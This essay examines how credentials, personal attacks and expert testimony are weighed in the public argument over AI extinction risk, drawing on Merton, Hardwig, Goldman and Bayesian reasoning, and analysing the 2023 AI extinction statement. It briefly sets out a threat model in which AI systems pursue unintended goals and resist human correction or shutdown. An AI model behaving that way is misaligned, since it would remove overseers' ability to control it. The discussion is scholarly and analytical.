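# Credentials and Personal Attacks in the Public Argument over AI Risk

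## The norm of judging claims apart from who makes them

Researchers, company leaders and commentators disagree publicly about whether artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. They argue partly about the technology, but much of the argument is about the participants' prizes, employers and associates. Two texts published a week apart in 2023 illustrate this.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". The sentence gave no argument but came with a list of names. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had the headline "Top AI Scientists Warn" and listed prize winners, writers of the standard textbooks, the two most cited computer scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies. On 6 June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen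 published an essay of nearly 7,000 words telling people to stop "freaking out" about AI, according to *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* (Guzman, 2023). The essay, *AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), called the movement that worries about AI risk a cult, which is a claim about the people in it rather than about AI. It also gave reasons that do concern AI, for instance that people own and control it as they do any other technology.

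Both texts offer a fact, or an alleged fact, about people and leave the audience to draw a conclusion about machines. One presents who signed it as a reason for belief, while the other presents who holds a belief as a reason to doubt it. A signatory's prizes and a believer's habits will not change what a future AI system does. It is harder to say whether an outsider can still learn something about the system from them.

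The claim in dispute, called here the extinction-risk claim, is that advanced AI has a non-negligible chance of killing all or nearly all humans. A person can accept this claim and still expect humanity to survive. In the usual account, developers build systems that outdo people at most tasks, the systems pursue goals that nobody intended, and people lose the power to correct them or switch them off. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026). The article's headline, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, opens with the speakers' standing. Readers have no record of past cases against which to check such a forecast.

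The Turing Award comes up constantly as a credential in this argument. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, has given it every year since 1966 for major contributions of lasting importance to computing, and it is commonly called the "Nobel Prize of Computing" (NSF, *Turing Awardees*). Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 award for their breakthroughs on deep neural networks, the layered programs that learn from examples and underlie current AI (ACM SIGAI, *AI Researchers Win Turing Award*, 2019). Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement, while LeCun rejects the extinction-risk claim.

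### Merton's universalism

Science has a norm against judging a claim by who makes it, and the American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave that norm its classic wording. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) described four rules to which scientists hold one another. He inferred them from how scientists write about their work and from their indignation when a colleague breaks a rule. The first is universalism, under which "truth-claims, whatever their source", must face the same impersonal tests of whether they fit observation and what science has already confirmed. He wrote that the race, nationality, religion, class and personal qualities of the person making the claim are "as such irrelevant".

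A chemist's nationality has no bearing in itself on whether her result is right. But Merton's words "as such" leave open the possibility that something about her could bear on whether to trust a report from her laboratory.

Merton wrote during the Second World War, with Nazi Germany in mind. The regime had driven Jewish scientists from their posts, and its supporters in the universities taught that physics had a race. Merton quoted a 1938 article in *Nature* by Johannes Stark, which claimed that the great physicists since Galileo had been "almost exclusively Aryans". To account for the exceptions, the regime's supporters also divided science into a good, practical Aryan kind and a bad, dogmatic kind practised by everyone else. Stark had won the Nobel Prize in Physics, so scientific eminence did not prevent the error. Merton replied that a Nuremberg decree cannot invalidate the Haber process.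 Fritz Haber, a chemist from a Jewish family, had found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and his method works whatever a government says about his ancestry.

Merton's other historical case, like the present dispute, involves a list of signatures. In 1914 ninety-three German scientists and scholars, among them Max Planck and Haber, signed a manifesto defending their country's conduct in the war. French and English colleagues responded by accusing German researchers of dishonesty and incompetence, and the French physicist Pierre Duhem claimed that German science as a whole had a national defect. Merton thought all of them had presented their politics as science. The parallel with 2023 is limited, since the AI scientists who signed were talking about their own field. But Merton also argued that accusing an opponent of national bias assumes that judgement ought to be free of it,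 so the accusers appealed to the norm even as they broke it. That argument applies to any exchange of such charges.

The second part of universalism is that scientific careers should be open to talent. Merton's example is John Graunt, a London shopkeeper who made a pioneering study of the city's death records. When the Royal Society hesitated to admit him, King Charles II told its members that if they found any more such tradesmen, they should admit them at once. The two parts belong together because a community that excludes people for reasons other than incompetence can't test the claims they would have made.

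Merton based the norm on the purpose of science, which he took to be extending certified knowledge, meaning statements of regularities that are confirmed by observation and logically consistent. Such statements are in effect predictions, and a prediction comes true or fails regardless of who made it. Scientists who judge claims by their author will therefore reject some true ones and accept some false ones. Merton added that scientists follow the norm because they believe it is morally right, as well as because it is efficient.

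Merton argued that fraud is rare in science because fellow experts can check results, and he thought this a better explanation than any special honesty in scientists. The check weakens when the audience is laypeople. Someone without training cannot tell a real scientific pronouncement from an imitation, and then, in Merton's phrase, "the borrowed authority of science bestows prestige on the unscientific doctrine". The argument about AI and extinction takes place mostly in front of laypeople.

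### Arguments that point to the speaker

An appeal to authority is an argument that a claim is true, or more likely to be true, because an expert or eminent person asserts it. A patient who takes a pill because a cardiologist recommends it relies on such an appeal, and few people would call that a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* treats the appeal as an error when the supposed authority isn't one, or is an authority in some other field, as when a film star endorses a medicine. According to the entry, it is also an error to rely on only some of the authorities when they disagree, which matters a good deal in the argument over AI risk.

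An ad hominem argument (Latin for "to the person") attacks a claim by citing the character, motives, associations or conduct of whoever makes it. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton spent much of his career classifying such arguments, and *Dialectical Argumentation with Argumentation Schemes* (Verheij 2002) counts twenty-one patterns in Walton's 1998 book on the subject. Four of them cover nearly all the ad hominem arguments in the AI dispute.

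The simplest kind of personal attack is abuse, which Walton calls the direct form. The attacker claims that the speaker is a bad person and that nobody should therefore accept the speaker's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which people reject Thompson's plan for the local wetlands because Thompson was once arrested for hunting without a licence, even though the plan may be excellent.

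Someone who accuses a speaker of bias is claiming that the speaker stands to gain. For example, a factory owner might publish measurements showing that the plant's pollution is within the legal limit, and the neighbours might dismiss them as self-serving. The neighbours have reason to want a second set of measurements, but the owner's interest does not make the first set wrong. Hitchcock notes in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* that textbooks often call this kind of accusation the "circumstantial" ad hominem. Walton uses "circumstantial" only for charges of inconsistency, so the plain names "charge of bias" and "charge of inconsistency" are less likely to confuse readers.

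To charge someone with inconsistency is to claim that their conduct contradicts their advice. Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, gives the example of a parent who smokes but tells a child not to. The child answers, "You smoke yourself." If the child means that the parent may not be sincere, the objection is fair, and the parent can reply that nicotine is addictive and quitting has proved too hard. If the child means that smoking must therefore be harmless, the objection fails, because the evidence about lungs is the same whoever presents it. Some alleged inconsistencies also turn out not to be real. For example, a hunter accused of cruelty for killing animals for sport may reply that the critic eats beef. Walton cites the logician Augustus De Morgan, who observed in 1847 that the two cases would match only if the critic butchered animals for fun.

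Guilt by association involves two inferences: that a speaker is a bad person because they belong to a group that deserves moral condemnation, and that nobody should accept the speaker's argument because the speaker is a bad person. Suppose a resident asks the town council for a new bus route and another resident answers that she belongs to a party full of crooks. Verheij treats the two inferences separately, which is useful because either can fail without the other. She may be honest despite her party, and the town may need the bus even if she is dishonest. Calling a group a "cult" condemns it in the same way, and people who hear the word before they hear the group's case may never consider that case. Walton calls an attack made before the audience has formed an opinion "poisoning the well." An account of his work in Scientific American gives the example of reminding people of Tom Cruise's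 ties to Scientology before they have seen his film.

These patterns date back at least to 1824, when the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham listed the tricks that members of Parliament used to stop reforms, including accusations of bad character, bad motive, inconsistency and "suspicious connections". He thought these accusations all drew attention "from the measure to the man".

Walton held that some such arguments are legitimate. A lawyer who shows that a witness has often lied is directly attacking the witness's character, and courts rightly allow it because the jury has little to go on except the witness's word. He therefore supplied critical questions for each pattern, asking whether the allegation about the person is true, whether character matters in this kind of discussion, and whether the attacker concludes that the claim is false or only that the speaker's support for it should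 count for less. Most of the trouble comes from sliding from the weaker conclusion to the stronger. Writers can keep the two apart. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected a former AI company employee's warning of extinction but also objected to attacks on the man's character.

The genetic fallacy, a close relative of the ad hominem argument, is treating the origin of a belief as proof that the belief is false. Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies* covers it alongside personal attacks. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring shape of the benzene molecule came to him in a reverie about a snake biting its tail. A daydream is poor evidence for a chemical structure, but he was right about the ring. Unlike an ad hominem argument, the genetic fallacy does not require a speaker to attack, so a person can commit it about a belief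 that everyone holds or about one of their own. Andreessen's essay describes murderous software and robots as something "you see in the movies". A reader who concluded from that remark alone that the danger is unreal would be committing the fallacy, since films also depict real dangers, as they did with deadly pandemics before 2020.

### Why people rely on experts anyway

The American philosopher John Hardwig explained why almost nobody can follow the norm of ignoring the speaker and examining the claim. He began *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) by listing things he believed without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalled because of its carburettor. He could have looked into any one of these but not all of them, and for some, such as relativity, he doubted that he had the mathematical ability to follow the proof however long he tried.

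In Hardwig's account, an expert, A, has investigated a proposition, p, and has good reasons to believe it. A layperson, B, has not investigated p and may not even be able to understand A's reasons. But B can have good reasons to think that A knows what A is talking about. Hardwig held that this makes B's belief in p rational but denied that it gives B evidence for p. The case for p, after all, is no stronger once B has heard of A's work, and a chain of people who each trust the next must end with someone who has the evidence.

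Hardwig rejected the objection that a layperson should read up and decide independently instead of relying on an expert. He thought such independence was a romantic ideal with bad results. Someone who always insisted on it would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". Checking the expert's reputation doesn't remove the reliance on experts, since it means asking other experts.

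Scientists also have to take claims on trust. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about fifty person-years on equipment, and then some fifty physicists spent perhaps another fifty person-years collecting data. The groups that analysed the data measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. One participant told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the work. Many of the 99 would not have known how a given number in their own paper was produced, and they trusted their colleagues for it, as readers trust the results of earlier papers.

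Hardwig concluded that a layperson who recognises someone as an expert on a question cannot rationally refuse to defer, except on ad hominem grounds. The layperson may object that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues or giving way to pressure from them. Such objections are sometimes good grounds for not deferring, and they matter more to outsiders than to fellow experts. Other physicists can test a biased physicist's argument, which limits the harm, but an outsider has only the physicist's word and can examine little besides the physicist's honesty.

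Merton and Hardwig do not strictly contradict each other. Merton described how scientists ought to treat claims they can test, and Hardwig described what people may believe when they cannot test a claim themselves. The extinction-risk claim fits neither description well. Specialists can examine the arguments for it but cannot run an experiment that would settle it. Laypeople who want to defer to experts must first decide who the experts are, and Hardwig's standard is sustained inquiry into the question at issue. The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award received it for making neural networks work, which is not obviously the same as studying what machines more capable than people would do.

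The three also disagree. Hardwig offered little help for cases where experts are divided. He wrote that a layperson who cannot rank them must either suspend belief or settle the question on some "admittedly nonrational basis". Suspending belief is uncomfortable when the question is whether to slow down a technology that companies are already building. Voters and officials will act on some view, or fail to act, and most of them will have to judge the people talking to them as they form that view.

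## When a speaker's identity counts as evidence

Hardwig thought that a layperson who cannot rank disagreeing experts has no rational way to choose between them. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was more hopeful. He agreed that laypeople rarely have an expert's reasons for a belief, but thought they could have reasons to believe that one expert knows more than another. He gives the example of someone resting in a parked car with their eyes closed, who hears a stranger describe the make and colour of each passing car. It is reasonable to believe the stranger until the listener looks up and sees that the stranger is blindfolded and facing away from the road. The cars are the same, but the listener no longer has any reason to believe the descriptions.

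### Testimony and argument

The blindfold matters because the listener had only the stranger's word. The stranger gave testimony, a statement that the listener is asked to believe because the speaker says it, rather than an argument, which the listener could check.

Samuel Johnson drew this distinction between testimony and argument at a party in London on 30 May 1784. Another guest, Sir James Johnston, had said that he ignored barristers' arguments before the House of Commons because they were paid to speak. Johnson answered that "argument is argument" and that a listener has to attend to a good one, though he might disregard testimony he knew had been bought. According to Boswell's *The Life of Samuel Johnson, LL.D*, Johnson borrowed an image from Francis Bacon, in which testimony is like an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, while argument is like an arrow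 from a crossbow, which hits just as hard when a child shoots it.

Logic supports Johnson's view. An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are, and this does not depend on who states it. Suppose a barrister argues that her client could not have robbed a shop in Leeds at noon, because he was buying petrol in London at half past eleven and nobody can cover the distance in half an hour. Neither her fee nor her client's criminal record affects whether that inference is valid. But the premise about the petrol depends on a cashier's testimony, and a juror who learns that the client's brother paid the cashier has good reason to doubt it.

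Most public arguments combine reasoning with facts that the audience has to take on trust. Someone who argues that AI models are becoming hard to control will often cite an experiment that the audience cannot repeat, so the audience depends on the honesty and competence of the people who ran it. The same is true when someone cites an experiment to show that the models are safe. A speaker's identity therefore doesn't affect whether the reasoning is valid, but it can affect how far to trust the facts that go into it.

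### How far a warning should move a listener

Bayes' rule gives the change in belief that a piece of evidence warrants, and its simplest version uses odds. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

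Suppose a man who lives below a dam thinks there is a 10% chance that it is unsafe. An engineer inspects the dam and warns the town about it. She would have a 60% chance of giving such a warning if the dam were unsafe and a 20% chance if it were sound, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying his odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives 3 to 9, a 25% probability that the dam is unsafe.

Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 dams like this one, 100 are unsafe, and the engineer warns about 60 of them. The other 900 are sound, and she warns about 180 of those. So 60 of her 240 warnings, or 25%, are correct. Although most of her warnings are false alarms, a warning should still raise the man's belief that the dam is unsafe from 10% to 25%. Her silence would have lowered it to about 5%.

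Now suppose that the engineer's firm will get the repair contract, so she would warn the town with probability 0.6 whatever the state of the dam. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the man's belief goes back to 10%. A neighbour who says the contract proves that the dam is sound is mistaken, because a warning she would have given anyway is not evidence in either direction.

A warning lowers belief in a claim only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the claim is false. Such speakers are unusual, but a corrupt inspector might pass unsafe dams for a bribe and condemn sound ones whose owners refuse to pay. If he condemns an unsafe dam with probability 0.2 and a sound one with probability 0.6, the ratio is one third, the odds that the dam is unsafe become 1 to 27, and the man's belief falls to about 3.6%.

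Often the man will not know whether the contract influenced the engineer. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, show how to include that doubt by averaging the honest case and the biased case, weighted by their probabilities. If he thinks there is an even chance that the contract settled what she would say, her chance of condemning a sound dam is midway between 0.2 and 0.6, or 0.4. The ratio is then 1.5, and his belief rises to about 14%.

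| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the dam is unsafe | Chance of warning if it is sound | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest engineer | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 25% |
| Engineer with an even chance of bias | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Engineer who would warn regardless | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 10% |
| Corrupt inspector | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 3.6% |

Doubt about a speaker's honesty also limits how much that speaker can persuade. Suppose the engineer, if honest, would condemn every unsafe dam and no sound one. If there is an even chance that the contract has decided the matter for her, her warning still raises the man's belief only to about 23%. More credentials won't raise it further, but a second inspector might, and so might a calculation that the man can check. Hahn and colleagues derived this limit from Bayes' rule and found in two experiments that people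 weigh source and content together in roughly the way the rule requires.

People who cite experts usually assume that the likelihood ratio is above 1. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, asks what justifies this assumption. It can be checked for dam engineers, because they have seen dams fail and others can compare their warnings with what happened. Nobody has measured the probabilities needed to calculate the ratio for warnings that AI will cause human extinction, or for assurances that it won't. Two readers may therefore assign ratios of 3 and 1 to the same famous scientist's statement, with nothing to settle which is right.

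### Claims that people make for bad reasons

Any large movement includes people who hold its beliefs for poor reasons, and opponents tend to quote them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, wrote that embarrassing believers in flying saucers are not evidence against aliens unless aliens would suppress saucer cults, making them rarer in a world with aliens. *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, an entry on the community site LessWrong, says that faulty reasoning does not produce "antitrue" conclusions that a listener can reverse to get the truth.

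The blogger Scott Alexander thought this too strong, and replied in *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* (2011) with a story about two respected archaeologists, both Mormons. One announces evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and the other that Zulus descend from Australian Aborigines. The claims sound equally strange, but Mormons already have a religious reason to believe in Israelite descent, so Alexander would expect some of them to report evidence for it whether or not any existed. Nobody has a reason to invent the Australian connection, so he would be more interested in reading that paper. He would lose much of that interest if he then learned that a large Mormon community believed in the Australian connection on scriptural grounds.

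The bad believers in this story show that the claim is the kind people make without evidence, which lowers the likelihood ratio for the next person who makes it. As Alexander concluded, such discounting can return belief to where it was before anyone spoke, but no lower. One of his readers pointed out that belief can fall further if many people badly want to find evidence for a claim, search for years and find very little, because the evidence probably isn't there. That is a fair inference, but it depends on the results of the search, so an opponent who uses it has to show that people searched and what they found.

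Philosophers have recently taken up a version of this problem under the name "unwelcome epistemic company". *You can always discredit one true story by setting up ten others* describes it as the reverse of disagreeing with a well-informed equal: a person discovers that someone unreliable, or someone with abhorrent values, agrees with them. Whether that should shake their confidence depends on which row of the table the ally belongs to. They have reason to reconsider only if the ally resembles the corrupt inspector, not if the ally talks at random.

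### Several experts

If a second engineer inspects the dam separately and also warns the town, with the same probabilities as the first, the man can multiply by 3 again. His odds, which started at 1 to 9, are now 9 to 9, so his belief is 50%. A third such warning would bring it to 75%. The calculation assumes that the engineers are independent, meaning that once the state of the dam is fixed, what one of them says makes no difference to what another will say.

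If the second engineer only repeats what the first has said, the man should stay at 25%. Goldman proved this with Bayes' rule. Once expert X has made a claim, expert Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the probability that Y would agree if it were true, divided by the probability that Y would agree if it were false. A blind follower always agrees, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who agrees with X 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds nothing if the figure is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman compares such agreement to that of a guru's disciples, and to a rumour, which does not become more credible when a fourth person repeats it.

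Many real cases fall in between. Suppose the second engineer reads her colleague's report, looks for errors, and signs it with probability 0.9 if the dam is unsafe and 0.6 if it is sound. Her signature has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the man's probability that the dam is unsafe from 25% to 33%. Goldman allows that agreement adds evidence when Y reached the view by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or when Y started from X's reasons but tested them against objections X had not considered. In either case, Y had some chance of catching X's mistake.

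The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that laypeople may treat experts as independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in one field often take their views from the same third person or group even when they have never influenced each other. This matters whenever anyone counts the experts on each side. Goldman's own example is that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them. In the dam case, if ten engineers repeat one colleague's warning, together they multiply the odds that the dam is unsafe by only 3. If two others inspect the dam separately and declare it sound, and each had a 0.2 probability of doing so if it is unsafe and 0.6 if it is safe, each assurance multiplies those odds by a third. The man ends up with a 3.6% probability that the dam is unsafe, although the warnings outnumber the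 assurances by five to one. If the assurances had been the copies instead, the same arithmetic would have favoured the warnings.

### What a layperson can find out about experts

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between two experts:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by people in a position to judge expertise, including formal credentials
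4. the experts' interests and biases
5. the experts' track records

Arguments are of limited help to a layperson because they usually contain statements that only a specialist can assess. Goldman thinks a layperson can still learn from watching a debate. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, the first probably knows the subject better, even if the audience can't judge the answers. He warns that quick, polished answers are poor evidence of expertise, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing the subject.

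Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement. A university that grants a degree certifies that the holder has mastered the field's methods and accepted facts, as existing degree holders understand them. A degree is therefore only as reliable as the field itself, and if a whole discipline shares a bias, its credentials will reflect that bias and outsiders will find it hard to detect. Goldman mentions research communities that exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders because they are competing for money.

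On interests, he cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This gives readers good reason to be wary of a favourable report from a company. But the figures alone don't show that a given drug fails to work, or that the companies' researchers distorted anything, since companies may choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs.

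Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. An ordinary person in 2001 could not say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to tell. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right in advance must have knowledge that others lack. The method works badly for extinction, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct prediction, and each year without a catastrophe is consistent with both a low risk and a risk that begins later. Forecasters on both sides also make predictions that readers can check, such as what AI models will be able to do by a certain year. A good record on capabilities is some evidence that a forecaster understands AI, but weaker evidence that they are right about whether people will stay in control of it.

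*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) doubts that attempts of this kind will reliably leave laypeople with better-justified judgements. Goldman called the layperson's situation "often daunting". The kind of evidence he considered best is mostly missing for extinction from AI, so laypeople have to rely on experts' credentials, numbers and motives more heavily than such evidence can comfortably support.

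### When the argument makes the speaker redundant

Suppose a chess grandmaster says that White can force checkmate in three moves. A beginner has good reason to believe this, and much better reason than if a passer-by had said it. The grandmaster then shows the moves, and the beginner checks every possible reply and finds that each one leads to mate. The grandmaster's title now adds nothing, because the beginner would be just as sure if the passer-by had shown the same moves.

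In the language of probability, the argument screens off the speaker. One fact screens off another when, once the first is known, the second gives no further information about the claim. Writing P for probability:

P(claim, given the argument and the expert's belief) = P(claim, given the argument)

When experts believe a claim because of an argument, their belief adds no evidence for a listener who has the whole argument and can assess it, just as an engineer who repeats a colleague's view adds no evidence to it. But someone who knows only what the experts believe can still learn from the argument. A person told only that a grandmaster believes there is a checkmate would still learn a good deal from seeing the moves.

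Screening off applies to a speaker's faults as well as to credentials. If the man below the dam could verify all of the engineer's measurements and calculations, neither her qualifications nor her firm's contract would matter to him any longer. A critic who then brought up the contract would be attacking testimony the man no longer relied on.

In practice he can't verify everything. He might follow each line of the calculation without knowing whether the formula suits a dam built on clay, or whether the engineer left out a survey that gave a different answer. Chess presents the same difficulty when no checkmate is forced. When a grandmaster says a position is "slightly better for White", a beginner can see every piece on the board but still has to take the judgement on trust, because it comes from years of experience with similar positions.

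A listener who cannot fully assess an argument therefore still learns something from who accepts it. The ratio shrinks towards 1 as the listener's competence grows. It also depends on who accepts the argument. If the dam's owner hires an engineer to rebut the warning and she comes back convinced by it, her agreement is strong evidence, because she had a strong incentive to find a flaw.

The arguments about AI and extinction are closer to the judgement about White's advantage than to the checkmate. They rely on premises about how future systems will acquire goals and how well people will be able to correct those systems, and specialists who have studied these premises disagree about them. A diligent reader can depend less on the specialists but will still depend on them to some extent. Some specialists accept the arguments after studying them and others remain unconvinced, and both facts are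 informative.

### Debunking arguments

A critic may try to explain away the belief of an entire group at once. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, and Korman, in *Debunking arguments*, lists sixteen subjects in which people use them, from colour and mathematics to morality and religion. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the form:

1. Causal premise: a certain process explains why the person believes the claim.
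2. Epistemic premise: that process does not track the truth.
3. Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

In the plainest example, someone believes a claim because a coin came up heads. They have no justification for it, since the coin would have landed the same way had the claim been false. Wishful thinking works similarly. Kahane describes a doting mother who admires what her son does but would have admired the opposite just as much.

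The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks. Kahane's example is a medical theory that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease had some influence, it may only have drawn Marx's attention to something he had independent reason to believe. Or it may have given him the idea and led him to look for reasons, which may have been good ones. Every belief has some irrelevant causes in its history. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no evidence against relativity. An irrelevant cause debunks a belief only if it explains the belief so completely that the evidence played no part. Kahane complains that writers in the humanities and social sciences often make a surprising guess about where a view came from, treat the guess as established, and then declare the view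 discredited.

Even a successful debunking argument shows only that certain people are not justified in holding a belief. It does not show that the belief is false, which is how it differs from the genetic fallacy. In the same way, discounting the warning from the engineer with the contract takes the listener back to 10% and no lower. Kahane adds that both sides of a dispute may be open to debunking. One critic could trace the fear of AI to films, and another could trace the dismissal of it to shares in AI companies. If both explanations were correct and complete, neither group's belief would count as evidence, and the question about AI would be as open as before.

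Debunking is most damaging when people have no more reasons to give and are relying on intuition. If someone puts the probability of extinction at 20% and can't say where the number came from, there may be nothing to discuss except how they came to feel that way. If they have given reasons, a critic who wants to reject the claim has to address those too.

### Four questions for each case

Walton drew up critical questions for appeals to expert opinion, as he did for personal attacks. *Trust based on bias* quotes several, including whether the expert is personally reliable, whether other experts agree and whether the expert's assertion is based on evidence. Four similar questions suit the dispute over AI, and they apply equally to people who warn of extinction and people who dismiss the warnings.

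Whether a speaker's identity counts as evidence depends partly on whether the speaker offers testimony or an argument. The 2023 extinction statement was pure testimony, so facts about the signatories bear on it directly. Andreessen's remark that people own and control AI is a reason readers can examine, and his investments do not refute it. When a text contains both, a critic can discount the testimony but still has to answer the argument.

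*Does the credential fit the claim?* Goldman distinguishes knowing the answers to a field's main questions from knowing the evidence and arguments that bear on them. Nobody can yet show that they have the right answer about extinction, so a credential here can certify at most familiarity with the evidence and arguments. A career in machine learning does not guarantee even that familiarity. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many highly skilled AI experts had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew least about the concepts were also the least worried. ("P(doom)" is the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The correlation could arise because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry go and learn the arguments.

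Agreement among several speakers deserves more weight if they examined different evidence, if they formed their views before they met, or if at least one of them changed their mind and had something to lose by it. A shared employer, funder or teacher is a reason to give their agreement less weight. Sceptics can copy one another as easily as people who sign warnings can.

An attack on a speaker bears on their reliability if it gives a reason to think they would have made the same claim even if it were false. A salary that depends on the conclusion is such a reason, as is a history of confident predictions that failed, but rudeness is not. Membership in a strange group is a reason only if the group recruits people who already hold the view, or rewards its members for repeating it and punishes them for doubting it. The critic has to produce evidence that the group does this.

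## The 2023 extinction statement and the 2025 superintelligence statement

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence, 22-word statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had already signed it.

According to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, kept the one-sentence statement short so that people who disagreed about the particular dangers or remedies could sign it. He said a menu of thirty proposals "dilutes the message". The center first showed the statement to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. It then circulated inside several large AI companies, where some employees signed it.

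The Center for AI Safety gave its aims in a short preface to its *Statement on AI Risk*. It wanted to "open up discussion" of dangers that people found hard to raise, and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took them seriously. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Researchers who worry about extinction may keep quiet because their colleagues seem unworried, when those colleagues are keeping quiet for the same reason. A public list of signatories ends this by showing them that others share their concern. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concern only in private, and he said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a "handful of doomers".

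A signature is very good evidence of what the signer believes, since people are the best authorities on their own opinions. Hinton's signature more or less settles whether he is worried, but it is much weaker evidence that his worry is justified.

### The names and the press release

PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* noted at the time that Hinton and Bengio were the top two names on the list, which is not alphabetical. In the version online in January 2026, they are still first, followed by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The center labels each person as one of the "AI Scientists" or one of the "Other Notable Figures". The first fifty people include 29 AI Scientists and 21 Other Notable Figures. Twenty of the fifty are listed with a post at a company that builds AI models.

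The Center for AI Safety went further in its press release than the signatories had in the statement. The headline put the risk from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signatories had agreed only that both dangers deserve priority, not that they are comparable in size. The center also described the signatories as a coalition "establishing the risk of extinction" as one of the world's most important problems. Signatures can't establish the risk, only that people hold an opinion about it. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

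The release lists "Three Turing Award winners" among the signatories: Hinton, Bengio and Martin Hellman. Hinton and Bengio won for AI research on neural networks. Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, shared the 2015 award with Whitfield Diffie for public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages over an open line.

The phrase is accurate, and the center lists Hellman among the other notable figures. But the headline above it uses the words "Top AI Scientists", and a reader who vaguely remembered the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award could easily conclude that all of them had signed, although LeCun had not.

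Hellman has also written about the risk of nuclear war since the 1980s, which is more relevant to the statement than his prize. The list now includes three people with Turing Awards for AI, because Andrew Barto, who signed in 2023 as a textbook author, shared the 2024 award for reinforcement learning, a way of training programs by reward. The award presumably didn't add to what Barto knew about extinction, so a reader who gave his signature more weight because of it would be responding to a change in his reputation.

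### Weighing the signatures

The signatories did not say how AI might kill everyone, how likely this was, or when it might happen. Elsewhere, the center described possible routes, such as AI-designed chemical weapons and machines that people can no longer control, but signing did not require accepting any of them. People who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign. Because the statement contains no argument to examine, a reader can only ask about the people who signed it.

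The signatories' credentials vary widely in their relevance to the claim. The list includes a member of Congress, a constitutional lawyer, an environmental writer and several experts on climate and arms control. An arms-control expert can speak with authority about what other global dangers look like and how governments deal with them, but to compare AI with those dangers she has to rely on the AI scientists, as any other reader does.

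Critics of the statement are open to the same objection. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, who called the claim of an extinction risk "BS" and the statement a "look at me" by software people. She added that global warming and nuclear weapons are real, existing risks. Her career qualifies her to judge the risk from nuclear weapons, which the signatories had not disputed, but it gives her no special knowledge of AI.

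The signatures were also not independent of one another. An employee may have signed partly because the company's chief executive already had, and a professor partly because Hinton's name was at the top. By Goldman's reasoning about disciples and gurus, the signature of anyone who would have signed whatever Hinton signed adds no evidence beyond Hinton's own. If Hendrycks was right that many people had already held these worries privately, the order of signing matters less, but it would still matter whether the signatories had reached their opinions separately or taken them from the same few writers.

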